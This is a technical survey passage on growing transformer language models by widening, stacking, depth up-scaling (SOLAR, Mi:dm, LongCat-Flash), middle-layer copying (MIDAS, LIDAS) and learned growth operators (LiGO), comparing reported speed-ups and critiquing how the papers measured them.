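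The output layer scores each candidate token by multiplying the final vector by that token's row of weights, so repeating both to double the width also doubles the score. For example, the vector (3, 4) and the row (1, 2) give 11, but (3, 4, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 1, 2) give 22. HyperCloning corrects this by halving the output weights. Many models use a single table for both embedding and output, however, and halving it would distort the embedding. Wang, Su and colleagues therefore shrink the scale and offset of the last normalisation.

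Samragh and colleagues doubled the width of models from three openly available families, OPT (350 million to 1.3 billion parameters), Pythia (410 million to 1.4 billion) and OLMo (1 billion to 2.9 billion). The children reached the final accuracy of randomly initialised networks, averaged over ten tasks, 2.2 to 4 times faster. This speedup also leaves out the parents' training. The OLMo parent had been trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as its child. The OPT parent is a fairer test because it had been trained on only 30 billion.

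The four blocks in the matrix above are identical, so the symmetry problem should appear. Samragh and colleagues tried four ways of filling the matrix for Pythia, all of them exact. One added noise to one block and subtracted the same noise from its neighbour, so the noise cancels as long as the two halves of the input are equal. Another put W on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so two copies of the parent run side by side. All four beat random initialisation, but the diagonal version gained the least, and adding noise hardly improved on plain copies.

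Samragh and colleagues also tracked how similar the copied halves of each matrix remained. The similarity started at its maximum of 1 and fell in most layers. Before training, half of the singular values of the cloned OLMo matrices were zero, meaning that the matrices used only half of the available dimensions. After training, the singular values resembled those of a network trained from scratch. Samragh and colleagues suggest that dropout or another source of randomness broke the symmetry between the copies, so the symmetry may not break when a network is trained without such randomness.

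### Uneven widths

Engineers often want a width that isn't a multiple of the old one, such as 768 from 512. *LEMON* grows the network exactly in such cases by expanding the main vector and the insides of the blocks differently. The main vector gets 256 extra entries, each holding the mean of the original 512. With 64 entries per head, the number of heads rises from 8 to 12, and the four extra heads are copies. The copies don't prevent exact growth, because there is no normalisation between the heads and the output matrix. *LEMON* copies feed-forward units in the same way.

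Uneven widths give Wang, Su and colleagues a second way to break the symmetry between copies, besides unequal splits. The 256 extra entries are zero after normalisation, so the weights that multiply them can take any value without affecting the output. Giving a head and its copy different random values for these weights makes them differ from the start. For RMSNorm, the extra entries of the main vector are zeros rather than means, and the rest of the method is the same.

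*LEMON* tested its method by growing networks from 6 layers to 12 and from a width of 384 or 512 to 768. Transformers for image recognition matched the accuracy of training from scratch after 130 passes through the data instead of 300, a reduction of 56.7%. For a pre-norm version of BERT, the reduction in training was 33.2% from the wider parent and 25.5% from the narrower one. Part of the reduction comes from a learning rate that falls faster than usual, but the method still outperformed competing methods in an image experiment where they used the same schedule.

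*bert2BERT*'s two initialisations saved a third of the computation on BERT, but both did worse than training from scratch in the main image experiments. Results from one kind of transformer may therefore not carry over to another.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training*, make growth exact by masking each new unit, head or layer so that it contributes nothing at first. Its weights can therefore start at any values. Yao and colleagues report that random weights can do better than Net2Net's copies. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) takes the existence of exact methods as background and studies how to choose among several widened networks when there is little computation left to train them.

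### New blocks that do nothing at first

Adding depth is simpler than adding width, at least in a pre-norm transformer, because a block that outputs zeros changes nothing and can be inserted anywhere. An engineer only needs to set the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block to zero, along with any biases added there. The other weights can be random or copied from a neighbouring layer. As with zero-filled units, these weights start to change on the second training step.

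*LLaMA Pro* (2024) uses this construction to extend LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. It divides the layers into eight groups of four, copies the top layer of each group, sets the copy's two output matrices to zero, and places the copy directly above the original. The resulting model has 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters. The method freezes the 32 old layers to protect what the model could already do and trains only the new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics.

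In an earlier recipe, from *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) instead set the learned parameters of the new layer's normalisation to zero, so that the layer's blocks receive only zeros. In LLaMA, this prevents the feed-forward block from learning. Each hidden unit in that block multiplies two sums, after passing one through a smooth function that maps 0 to 0. When the input is zero, both sums are zero, and a small change to either one still leaves a product of zero. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight in the block, including the normalisation scale. The recipe can work with an ordinary activation function whose slope at zero is not zero, because a small change in its input then changes its output.

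Wang, Su and colleagues offer a second exact method, which fills the new block with cancelling pairs of units like Painter's. They also adapt new blocks to post-norm transformers, where even a block that adds nothing is followed by a normalisation. The trick is to move the old layer's learned scale and offset to the new layer above it. The vector is then normalised twice in a row, which has the same effect as once. (Their formula prints the two layers in the opposite order, which would not work.)

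An inactive block initially leaves the model's output unchanged wherever it is inserted, but its position can greatly affect training. *LLaMA Pro* added eight blocks to LLaMA 2 and trained them on legal text. Accuracy at spotting unfair contract terms was 75.1% with the blocks spread through the network, 61.0% with all at the top, and 0.8% with all at the bottom. The model with new blocks at the bottom also lost most of its general ability. The frozen layers above had not been trained on the kind of input that the new blocks came to produce.

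Some recent work describes a method as exact when it is exact only in certain cases. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026), which grows a vision transformer during training, adds blocks with zero output matrices, which is exact. It also adds heads one at a time and lengthens the main vector by copying its first 64 entries. This repeats the whole vector if it starts with 64 entries. Going from 128 to 192 repeats only half of it, as in the (3, 4, 4) case, so LayerNorm will change the values.

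The table lists the conditions for each operator. "Exact" means exact apart from rounding.

| Operator | What it changes | Exact? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bert2BERT*, function-preserving initialisation | Width | Sometimes | Every entry of the main vector must appear equally often; otherwise close |
| *bert2BERT*, advanced knowledge initialisation | Width | No | Borrows from the next layer up |
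| HyperCloning | Width | Yes | New width is a whole multiple of the old; query weights rescaled if heads get longer |
| *LEMON*, widening | Width | Yes | Extra entries hold the mean for LayerNorm or zero for RMSNorm, with rescaling; whole multiples only in post-norm networks |
| New heads or feed-forward units | Width inside a block | Yes | Outgoing weights start at zero |
| Longer queries and keys, filled with zeros | Length of each head's queries and keys | Yes | New key entries are zero; old key weights scaled up |
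| Longer main vector, filled with zeros | Width | Yes | RMSNorm, with its scale multiplied by √(old width/new width) |
| Block with zero output | Depth | Yes | Both output matrices and their biases start at zero; post-norm networks need the extra step above |

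## Duplicating layers: stacking and depth up-scaling

Stacking deepens a transformer by repeating copies of the parent's trained layers. Unlike added blocks with zero output, these copies act at full strength from the start, so the child computes a different function even though it keeps the parent's weights exactly. Its loss usually jumps when the layers are added, then tends to fall quickly. Companies have built models with up to 560 billion parameters this way.

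### Running a layer twice

If a layer adds f(h) to the main vector h, the parent passes on h + f(h). With two copies of the layer in a row, the child passes on

h + f(h) + f(h + f(h))

which is the same only if the second copy adds nothing. Suppose that the vector is a single number and the layer moves it halfway to 10. An input of 4 becomes 7 in the parent and 8.5 in the child. The child's result is different, but it lies further along the same path, and the layers above can probably still use it.

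Now suppose the layer converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. An input of 212 becomes 100 in the parent, but a second copy of the layer converts that 100 to 38. So repeating a layer should do little harm if the layer refines its input, but a lot of harm if it translates its input from one format to another. Very roughly, the first layers of a language model translate tokens into an internal format, the last few translate that format into predictions, and the layers in between refine their input.

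*Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2019) found signs of such repetition in BERT. In plots of attention weights at different depths, most heads attended to neighbouring tokens, to the marker at the start of the text, or to both, and many heads near the top had much the same pattern as heads near the bottom. A copy of a low layer might therefore be useful higher up.

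Their method, StackBERT, trains a 3-layer network for 50,000 steps, then places a copy of it on top of the original and trains the resulting 6 layers for 70,000 steps. It then doubles the depth again and trains the 12 layers for 280,000 steps. The total is 400,000 steps, the same as for the 12-layer BERT they trained from scratch. Both networks reached a similar loss, but stacking took 338 hours, including the training of the smaller networks, while training from scratch took 441. Most of this 23% saving comes from the early steps running faster on smaller networks, not from faster learning per step.

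Gong and colleagues also tried exact growth, by adding new layers on top with random weights and zero output. This saved no time. The heads in the new layers had still not learned useful patterns after 70,000 steps, whereas the copied heads in the stacked network had mostly kept or recovered their old patterns or developed new ones. This doesn't establish that exactness is a handicap, because the exact layers also started with random weights inside, while the stacked layers started with trained ones.

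### Eight operators compared

Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, ran a comparison that helps to separate the two. They trained a parent with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, grew it to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained the child on another 97.5 billion tokens. They tried four ways of setting the new weights, and used each to make the network either deeper or wider. The table gives the speed-up over training from scratch:

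| How the new weights start | Deeper | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the parent | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned combinations of the parent's weights | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Output weights zero | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random, behind a mask that hides them at first | −25.7% | −13.8% |

A speed-up of 49.1% means that training from scratch takes 1.49 times as much computation to reach the same loss, so growing the network saves about a third of the computation. These figures include the parent's training, unlike many in this field.

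The best operator, copying whole layers, is plain stacking. But the zero-output version, which copies trained layers in the same way as *LLaMA Pro*, came close, and it is exact. The masked random layers are exact too, and they were the slowest of all. Whether the new layers contain trained weights therefore seems to matter much more than whether the child starts with its parent's function. (The comparison may be unfair to masking, which its inventors designed for growth in many small steps. Du and colleagues grew the network in one.)

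Du and colleagues tested exactness more directly by mixing 20% random noise into the new weights of the child widened by copying. After 40 billion tokens, the noisy version's average accuracy was 0.41 points higher than the noiseless version's. They describe the noiseless operator as strictly function-preserving, but concede in an appendix that it can't preserve the function through RMSNorm. It has the (3, 4, 4) problem, so the experiment compares an inexact child with a more inexact one and provides little evidence about exact growth.

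HyperCloning reported large speed-ups from growing width, in contrast to the poor results for width here, but its figures leave out the parents' training. Its parents were also all trained on much more text. A parent trained on only 10 billion tokens gives the larger network less to inherit.

Stacking did at least as well in larger models. Du and colleagues trained parents with a quarter of the final depth on 10 billion tokens, then stacked four copies of their layers. A stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained from scratch on 300 billion. A stacked model with 3 billion parameters still did better after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It had trained on 290 billion tokens and averaged 57.3% on seven tests, while a model trained from scratch on 400 billion tokens and tuned the same way averaged 55.8%.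 In a much longer run with a smaller model, the speed-up shrank as training continued.

One weakness is that Du and colleagues didn't finish their training runs. They planned long runs but stopped them when the hardware was needed for other jobs, before the learning rate had finished its scheduled decay. Differences between unfinished runs don't always remain when the runs are completed.

### How much to train the parent, and which layers to repeat

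Repetition does nothing by itself. When Du and colleagues stacked an untrained network, the child learned no faster than one with ordinary random weights. A parent trained on just 1 billion tokens already gave a large speed-up. They fitted a formula for the best amount of parent training,

log₁₀ d = 0.88 × log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74

where d is the number of tokens, N the child's parameter count and C the total computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training, this gives about 11 billion tokens, or half a percent of the total. The formula extrapolates from models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it is a rough guide.

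The best growth factor was between 2 and 4, counting only non-embedding parameters. Repeating a two-layer parent 16 times still beat training from scratch, but growing from a one-layer parent did not.

To find out which layers are worth repeating, Du and colleagues turned a 6-layer parent into several different 24-layer children:

| Order of the parent's layers in the child | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–6, four times | Among the best |
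| 1–2, then 3–5 seven times, then 6 | Among the best |
| 1–3, then 4–6 seven times | Among the best |
| 1–2, then 3–4 ten times, then 5–6 | Middling |
| 1, then 2–4 seven times, then 5–6 | Middling |
| 1–3 seven times, then 4–6 | Worse than training from scratch |

They explain the differences partly by how many pairs of neighbouring layers in the child were also neighbours in the parent. Repeating an 8-layer parent three times keeps 21 of the child's 23 pairs. Tripling each layer in place (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on) keeps only 7, and a child built that way fell behind as training went on. But the worst order in the table keeps 74% of its pairs, the same as the second and third rows, so it also matters which layers the child repeats.

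Repeating only the early layers is harmful, which would be expected if they convert their input from one format to another. Stacking four copies of the whole parent works, which is harder to explain because a copy of layer 1 then receives the output of layer 6 at three points in the child. Perhaps the layers haven't specialised much after 10 billion tokens.

Du and colleagues also found that growing a network in one step worked better than growing it in two. A 6-layer network stacked directly to 24 layers scored 2.4 points higher on average than one stacked to 12 layers, trained further, and then stacked to 24.

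### SOLAR and its seam

Depth up-scaling starts from a finished model. In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) applied it to Mistral 7B, an openly available language model with 32 layers. They made two copies, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and put the second copy on top of the first. The new model runs Mistral's layers 1 to 24 and then its layers 9 to 32, so layers 9 to 24 appear twice. It has 48 layers and 10.7 billion parameters.

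At the seam, layer 24 feeds layer 9. In Mistral 7B, layer 9 received the output of layer 8, but here its input also includes the results added by 16 more layers. Layer 25 still follows a copy of layer 24, but its input also differs from that in Mistral 7B because it has passed through layers 9 to 24 twice.

Removing more layers makes the jump at the seam smaller but leaves a shallower child. For a parent with n layers and a cut of m layers from each copy, the child has 2 × (n − m) layers, and layer n − m feeds layer m + 1:

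| Layers cut from each copy | Layers in the child | Connection at the seam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 32 to 1 |
| 4 | 56 | 28 to 5 |
| 8 | 48 | 24 to 9 |
| 12 | 40 | 20 to 13 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 to 17, as in the parent |

Kim and colleagues chose 48 layers mainly to suit their hardware. The larger network at first performed worse than Mistral 7B but recovered rapidly with continued training. They attribute the recovery to the smaller mismatch between layers where the two copies join. This explanation is plausible, but their ablations don't test it because they vary the fine-tuning rather than the number of layers removed.

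SOLAR became well known for its scores on a public leaderboard, but the top scores belong to a version that had further training after growth:

| Test | Mistral 7B | SOLAR 10.7B | SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests | 60.97 | 66.04 | 74.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.16 | 65.48 | 66.21 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.83 | 55.50 | 64.75 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular errors) | 42.15 | 45.04 | 71.43 |

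The middle column shows the combined effect of growth and continued training. For the last column, Kim and colleagues also trained the model to follow instructions, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and averaged the weights of several resulting models. These steps account for 8.2 of the 13.2 points gained in the average score. The claim that SOLAR surpasses Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, a much larger model, holds only for this version. Before fine-tuning, SOLAR scored 66.04 and the corresponding Mixtral model scored 68.42.

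Even the first 5.1 points may not be due to depth, because the baseline is Mistral 7B as released, not a 32-layer Mistral 7B given the same continued training. In particular, the new data could account for much of the rise of almost 18 points on GSM8K.

Of these tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring disposition, since it tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score barely changed with growth and continued training, then rose 26 points with fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, which was not grown, scored 68.26. A habit that users notice in a grown model may therefore have little to do with the parent or the growth.

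### Later models grown in depth

The South Korean telecoms company KT used depth up-scaling for Mi:dm 2.0 and published scores from before and after the operation in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). KT trained a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters from scratch, then extended it to 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters:

| Test | 32 layers | 48 layers, before further training | 48 layers, after 100 billion tokens |
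|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.94 | 52.05 | 62.61 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 74.98 | 74.43 | 79.36 |
| KMMLU (Korean exam questions) | 29.36 | 29.60 | 47.67 |
| HAERAE (Korean language and culture) | 56.18 | 56.82 | 78.19 |
| GSM8K | 14.48 | 12.89 | 49.20 |

There was hardly any drop to recover from. The reason is probably how KT chose the layers. For each layer, its engineers compared the direction of the main vector before and after, and they copied layers that hardly changed it. If a layer barely turns the vector, running it twice barely turns it either. (KT writes that it copied the whole range from layer 7 to layer 29, but those 23 layers would have made 55. Copying 16 of them makes 48.)

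An unchanged score doesn't prove unchanged behaviour, since a model can score 52% twice while getting different questions right. The large gains in the last column don't show how much the extra depth helped, because KT also switched to more carefully selected data for this stage, with an emphasis on Korean, science and mathematics, and the table has no 32-layer model trained on the same data. KT later shrank the 48-layer model to 2.3 billion parameters by making it narrower, while keeping all 48 layers, including those added by duplication.

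*JAI-1* (2025) describes a Thai language model made by extending Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 40 layers to 64. SOLAR's rule with a cut of eight gives 64 layers, with layer 32 feeding layer 9. The paper also describes an alternative that divides the parent into blocks of consecutive layers and repeats selected blocks without changing their order. This is more flexible, but it creates several seams instead of one.

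The largest stacked model among these is LongCat-Flash, a mixture of experts from the Chinese technology company Meituan with 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for each token. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained a 14-layer network on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked a copy of the whole network on top to make 28 layers. Meituan also kept the training state, including the position in the learning-rate schedule, whereas StackBERT reset the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight.

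Meituan compared stacking with random initialisation in a smaller test model with 6 billion active parameters. The stacked network's loss rose at first, then fell faster than the randomly initialised network's and ended lower. The engineers saw this pattern consistently in their experiments. They conjecture that small models find good weights sooner, and that growth may keep the weights from collapsing into a less varied set. They also found signs that training the small model for too long makes the large one learn less from each token.

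LongCat-Flash and SOLAR duplicate layers in similar ways, but at opposite ends of training. Meituan had trained LongCat-Flash's 14-layer parent on well under 1% of the roughly 20 trillion tokens used in the main training run, while SOLAR's parent, Mistral 7B, was a fully trained model with its own knowledge and dispositions. If duplication passes on dispositions at all, SOLAR had far more to inherit.

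Instead of copying a layer, some methods fill the new one with the average of two existing layers. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, argue that unit 5 in one layer may do the same job as unit 80 in the next, so averaging by position mixes unrelated units. They match units by function before merging them, and report better results than with copying or simple averaging. They also found that new layers work better, and train more efficiently, near the top of the network. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *MIDUS*, still duplicate blocks but replace the copied feed-forward parts with a more efficient memory from which each attention head retrieves stored values.

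### Copying the middle

All of these methods aim to produce a good large model with less computation. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, asked whether duplication also changes what kind of model results. They grew networks gradually, for example from 4 layers to 24 by adding four at a time. An earlier method, gradual stacking, copies the last block of four layers at each step, while their method, MIDAS, copies the middle block.

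The speed-up here follows from the schedule. With six stages, suppose that stage i gets a share of the steps proportional to i², and that each step costs computation proportional to the current depth. The cost relative to full depth throughout is

(1³ + 2³ + … + 6³) / (6 × (1² + 2² + … + 6²)) = 441 / 546 = 0.81

so training is 1.24 times as fast. What remains to be seen is how good the model is at the end. Saunshi and colleagues trained every model on the same 500 billion tokens in the same order:

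| Model | Loss | Factual questions, no text supplied | Questions about a supplied text | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, from scratch | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
| 1 billion, copying the last layers | 2.024 | 11.0 | 31.6 | 17.3 |
| 1 billion, MIDAS | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 2 billion, from scratch | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2 billion, copying the last layers | 1.945 | 14.2 | 37.0 | 24.5 |
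| 2 billion, MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion, from scratch | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 8 billion, MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

Models grown with MIDAS never had a lower loss than models trained from scratch, but they scored 5 to 11 points higher on word problems at every size. Their recall of facts was about the same or slightly worse. So two models trained on identical data can predict text almost equally well and still differ in what they are good at because one of them was grown. Copying the last layers made the model worse at word problems, so duplication alone doesn't produce the advantage.

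Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens. They also introduced a variant, LIDAS, which copies the exact middle layers even when these straddle two blocks. Growing 8 layers to 12, the two methods produce these sequences of the old layers:

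- MIDAS: 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
- LIDAS: 1 2 3 4 5 6 3 4 5 6 7 8

SOLAR's rule produces the same layer sequence as LIDAS when the parent has 8 layers and two are cut from each copy. Unlike SOLAR, LIDAS applies such a step repeatedly, early in training.

Growth made training 29% faster, which corresponds to 23% less computation. The comparison models in the table have the full depth from the start. One uses LN-Scaling, a change to the normalisation designed to make late layers more useful. The "reasoning primitives" are small artificial tasks, such as finding c given that a = 3, b = 8 and c = a. The last column gives results on the same tasks after a final phase of training on mathematical text.

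| Model | Loss | Word problems | Primitives | Primitives after mathematical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million, from scratch | 2.18 | 3.69 | 30.06 | 33.12 |
| 360 million, LN-Scaling | 2.16 | 2.89 | 31.38 | 41.26 |
| 360 million, MIDAS | 2.18 | 4.39 | 28.18 | 35.14 |
| 360 million, LIDAS | 2.16 | 4.36 | 31.20 | 50.36 |
| 1.7 billion, from scratch | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 | 42.77 |
| 1.7 billion, LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.38 | 50.58 |
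| 1.7 billion, MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 | 55.46 |
| 1.7 billion, LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 | 53.00 |

The results from the larger models support the original finding, but those from the smaller models are less clear. Before training on the mathematical text, the smaller models grown with MIDAS scored lower on the primitives than those trained from scratch, and the word-problem scores of around 4% are too low to mean much.

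### What duplication adds

In ordinary transformers, the later layers often contribute little, and engineers can remove some of them with a modest loss in performance. To see how much each layer contributes in the 1.7-billion-parameter models, Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each layer to turn that layer's output directly into a prediction. On one of the primitives, the ordinary model had reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while both grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also reduced performance more in the grown models.

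Using late layers more can't be the only way to score better on the primitives. LN-Scaling raised the larger model's score on them by almost 10 points, more than MIDAS did, but by the same measures the model used its late layers no more than the ordinary model did. Grown models' greater use of late layers may therefore be a side effect of growth that contributes little to their better scores.

The grown models also tolerated having their middle layers rearranged. Kapl and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups of one, two, four or eight layers and measured accuracy without retraining. Swapping single layers did little harm to any model, except near the input. With larger groups, the ordinary model's accuracy fell quickly, and swapping groups of eight in the middle reduced it to chance. The grown models lost relatively little accuracy with groups of up to four and stayed above chance even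 with eight.

The sequences above suggest why. Right after MIDAS has turned 8 layers into 12, the first two blocks are identical, so swapping them changes nothing. Further training makes them differ, but apparently not enough to stop them being interchangeable. Saunshi and colleagues had already found that the weights of different layers in their stacked models stayed very similar until the end of training.

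The order of layers within a block still matters. Each layer in a block of four seems to have its own role. The attention part contributes least in the first layer of a block and most in the last, and the third layer directly uses the output of almost all earlier layers. Reversing four consecutive layers therefore hurt the grown models much more than swapping blocks did, especially when the four layers spanned two blocks.

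The growth itself produced this repeating pattern. It can't have come from the original parent, because that had only four layers and so only one block. The data and the final size don't explain it either, because the ordinary model had the same of both and lacked the pattern. This complicates studies of inheritance that compare a child with a network trained from scratch, because a trait found only in the child may have come from the parent or from the duplication.

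### Grown and looped networks

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. Growth by duplication also starts with identical layers in sequence, but their weights can then diverge during training. Saunshi and colleagues conjectured that this resemblance explains why their grown models did better on reasoning tasks. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) supports this conjecture by showing that looped models have a very similar bias towards reasoning over memorised knowledge, but it does not establish why the bias arises.

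Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, put the two kinds of network side by side. All the models in this table have the layer width of the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Network | Distinct layers | Layers run | Loss | Word problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 2.19 | 16.58 |
| All layers looped 6 times | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 3.35 | 33.84 |
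| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 5.42 | 35.42 |
| All layers looped twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 3.32 | 41.22 |
| Middle 4 layers looped 4 times | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 6.91 | 39.88 |
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 13.61 | 34.62 |
| Grown with LIDAS | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.18 | 48.02 |

Ordinary networks with 24 layers did no better on the primitives than those with 12. Running 12 layers twice improved performance without adding any weights, and growing the network also improved it. Applying similar operations repeatedly seems to help on these tasks, but ordinary training doesn't readily find that solution.

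The table supports this explanation less well for word problems. Looping all 12 layers lowered the word-problem score, looping only the middle layers raised it slightly, and every looped network scored far below the ordinary 24-layer one. Word problems probably require more knowledge than the primitives, and a network with fewer distinct layers can store less of it. A grown network has a full set of distinct layers, so it may get some of the benefit of looping without losing that storage capacity.

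Measurements inside the networks suggest that growing and looping share a mechanism. *From Growing to Looping* examined two looped networks closely and found that both relied on their late layers about as much as the grown network did. Their attention contributions also rose and fell in the same four-layer cycle as the grown network's. However, a network that looped all its layers was more sensitive to their order than grown networks were, while networks that looped only their middle layers were about as robust to reordering as grown ones.

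Kapl and colleagues also repeated a middle block at inference in grown models that had been trained without looping. This raised accuracy on some of the primitives by up to a factor of two.

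## Learning the growth rule from data: LiGO and its successors

Copying units and repeating layers are rules people worked out in advance. Wang, Panda and colleagues proposed learning the rule instead. Their method, LiGO (linear growth operator), searches for the map from parent to child that gives the child the lowest loss on real data. The child's ordinary training begins after this search.

### A map with too many numbers

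LiGO considers only linear maps from the parent's weights θ to the child's weights θ′, in which each child weight is a weighted sum of parent weights:

θ′ = M · θ

LiGO keeps the parent's weights θ fixed and searches for the matrix M that gives the best child weights, M · θ. The best M minimises the child's loss L(x; M · θ), averaged over training examples x.

M needs one entry for every pair of a child weight and a parent weight. Growing a single 2 × 2 matrix to 3 × 3 takes 9 × 4 = 36 entries. A BERT with 6 layers and a width of 512 has about 19 million weights in its layers' matrices, and one with 12 layers and a width of 768 has about 85 million. Growing the first into the second would require an M with about 1.6 quadrillion entries, which is far too many to store or train.

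Wang and colleagues therefore restrict M. They first widen each layer separately, by multiplying each of its matrices W on both sides:

W* = B · W · Aᵀ

B mixes the old rows of W into new rows, and A does the same for the columns. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.) For a single entry, this means

W*[i, j] = sum over k and l of B[i, k] × W[k, l] × A[j, l]

In an unrestricted map, the coefficient between W[k, l] and W*[i, j] could be any number. Here it must be the product of B[i, k] and A[j, l], which gives the map the structure of a Kronecker product. In the 2 × 2 example, A and B have six entries each, so 12 numbers replace 36. For a matrix that grows from 512 × 512 to 768 × 768, about 790,000 numbers replace 155 billion.

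LiGO then builds each layer of the child as a blend of the widened layers:

W′ᵢ = w[i, 1] × W*₁ + w[i, 2] × W*₂ + …

Each blending weight applies to a whole matrix, so growing 6 layers to 12 takes only 72 of them for each type of matrix.

### Copying and stacking as special cases

Wang and colleagues prove that this form includes several of the older rules. Take the earlier example of two hidden units with outgoing weights of 4 and 6, where Net2Net copies the second unit and the outgoing weights become 4, 3 and 3. LiGO does the same if B, applied to the incoming weights, and A, applied to the outgoing ones, are

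B = [ 1  0 ]  A = [ 1  0 ]
  [ 0  1 ]    [ 0  ½ ]
  [ 0  1 ]    [ 0  ½ ]

B repeats the second unit's incoming weights in full, and A repeats its outgoing weights at half strength.

Stacking corresponds to blending weights of 0 and 1. This table grows two layers to four, with the weights on old layers 1 and 2 in each cell:

| New layer | Stacking | Repeating each layer in place | A possible learned blend |
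|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.1, 1.0 |

Any other order of copied layers, including SOLAR's, is also a table of zeros and ones.

### Training the map

Like *bert2BERT*, LiGO has to widen the main vector in the same way throughout a transformer, so it uses the same matrix for the embedding table and for every block that reads from or writes to the main vector. Queries, keys and values each have their own row map. The attention output matrix reads what the value matrix produces, so it uses the value matrix's row map as its column map. The two matrices of the feed-forward block share a map in the same way. If all layers use the same maps, as in the published algorithm, the BERT example needs about 7.9 million numbers for width and 576 for depth.

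Each training step computes the child's weights from the current maps, runs the child on a batch of data, and adjusts the maps to lower the loss. After 100 steps, the engineer computes the child's weights one last time, discards the maps and trains the child as usual.

Sharing maps forces A to equal B between the two feed-forward matrices, a constraint that the proof about special cases doesn't cover. In the Net2Net example, both copies would keep the full outgoing weight of 6, and the output would rise from 26 to 44. A ReLU network could avoid this by multiplying the copies' incoming and outgoing weights by 1/√2, but this doesn't work with the smooth activation function in BERT and GPT-2. So LiGO for transformers can't, in general, reproduce Net2Net's exact widening.

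### What LiGO saved

The main experiments grew the 6-layer BERT above to the 12-layer one, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with a width of 384, to DeiT-B, which has a width of 768. The table gives the computation saved compared with training from scratch:

| Method | BERT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the smaller model | −5.7% | −11.2% |
| *bert2BERT* | 29.0% | 40.8% |
| StackBERT | 34.1% | 23.8% |
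| MSLT | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| LiGO | 44.7% | 55.4% |

The BERT grown with LiGO then averaged 82.6 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 82.3 for the one trained from scratch. LiGO saved less when growing GPT-2 from 117 million to 345 million parameters, at 22.5%. It saved about 39% with a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters, but in a trial of only 15,000 steps.

These figures include the compute used to train the maps but not the compute used to train the parent. The small BERT had trained for 220,000 steps, each using roughly 22% as much compute as a step of the large one. That adds about 12% of the compute needed to train the large model from scratch, which would cut LiGO's saving to around 32%, slightly below StackBERT's. Wang and colleagues also tried a parent trained for only 50,000 steps, which saved 35.2%, or about 32% after counting the parent's training. An engineer who already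 has a trained parent can ignore this extra compute, but one who has to train the parent first would gain little by choosing LiGO over stacking.

The saving came from both dimensions. Growing only the depth of a BERT from 6 layers to 12 saved 51.7%, and growing only the width from 512 to 768 saved 41.6%. Training the maps for longer was no use:

| Steps spent on the maps | Saving |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.7% |
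| 500 | 44.5% |
| 1,000 | 44.2% |
| 10,000 | 38.9% |

When the growth rule was trained for up to 1,000 steps, the larger network needed the same 215,000 steps of continued training to match the model trained from scratch. When the rule was trained for 10,000 steps, the larger network needed 214,000.

### What the child keeps of the parent's function

LiGO's objective measures how well the child predicts the data, not whether its predictions match its parent's. The grown DeiT-B classified 72% of images correctly before continued training, whereas its parent, DeiT-S, normally reaches about 80%, so the map had lost some of the parent's ability. However, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the grown BERT on the language tasks without any continued training, it averaged 81.0, compared with 80.4 for its parent.

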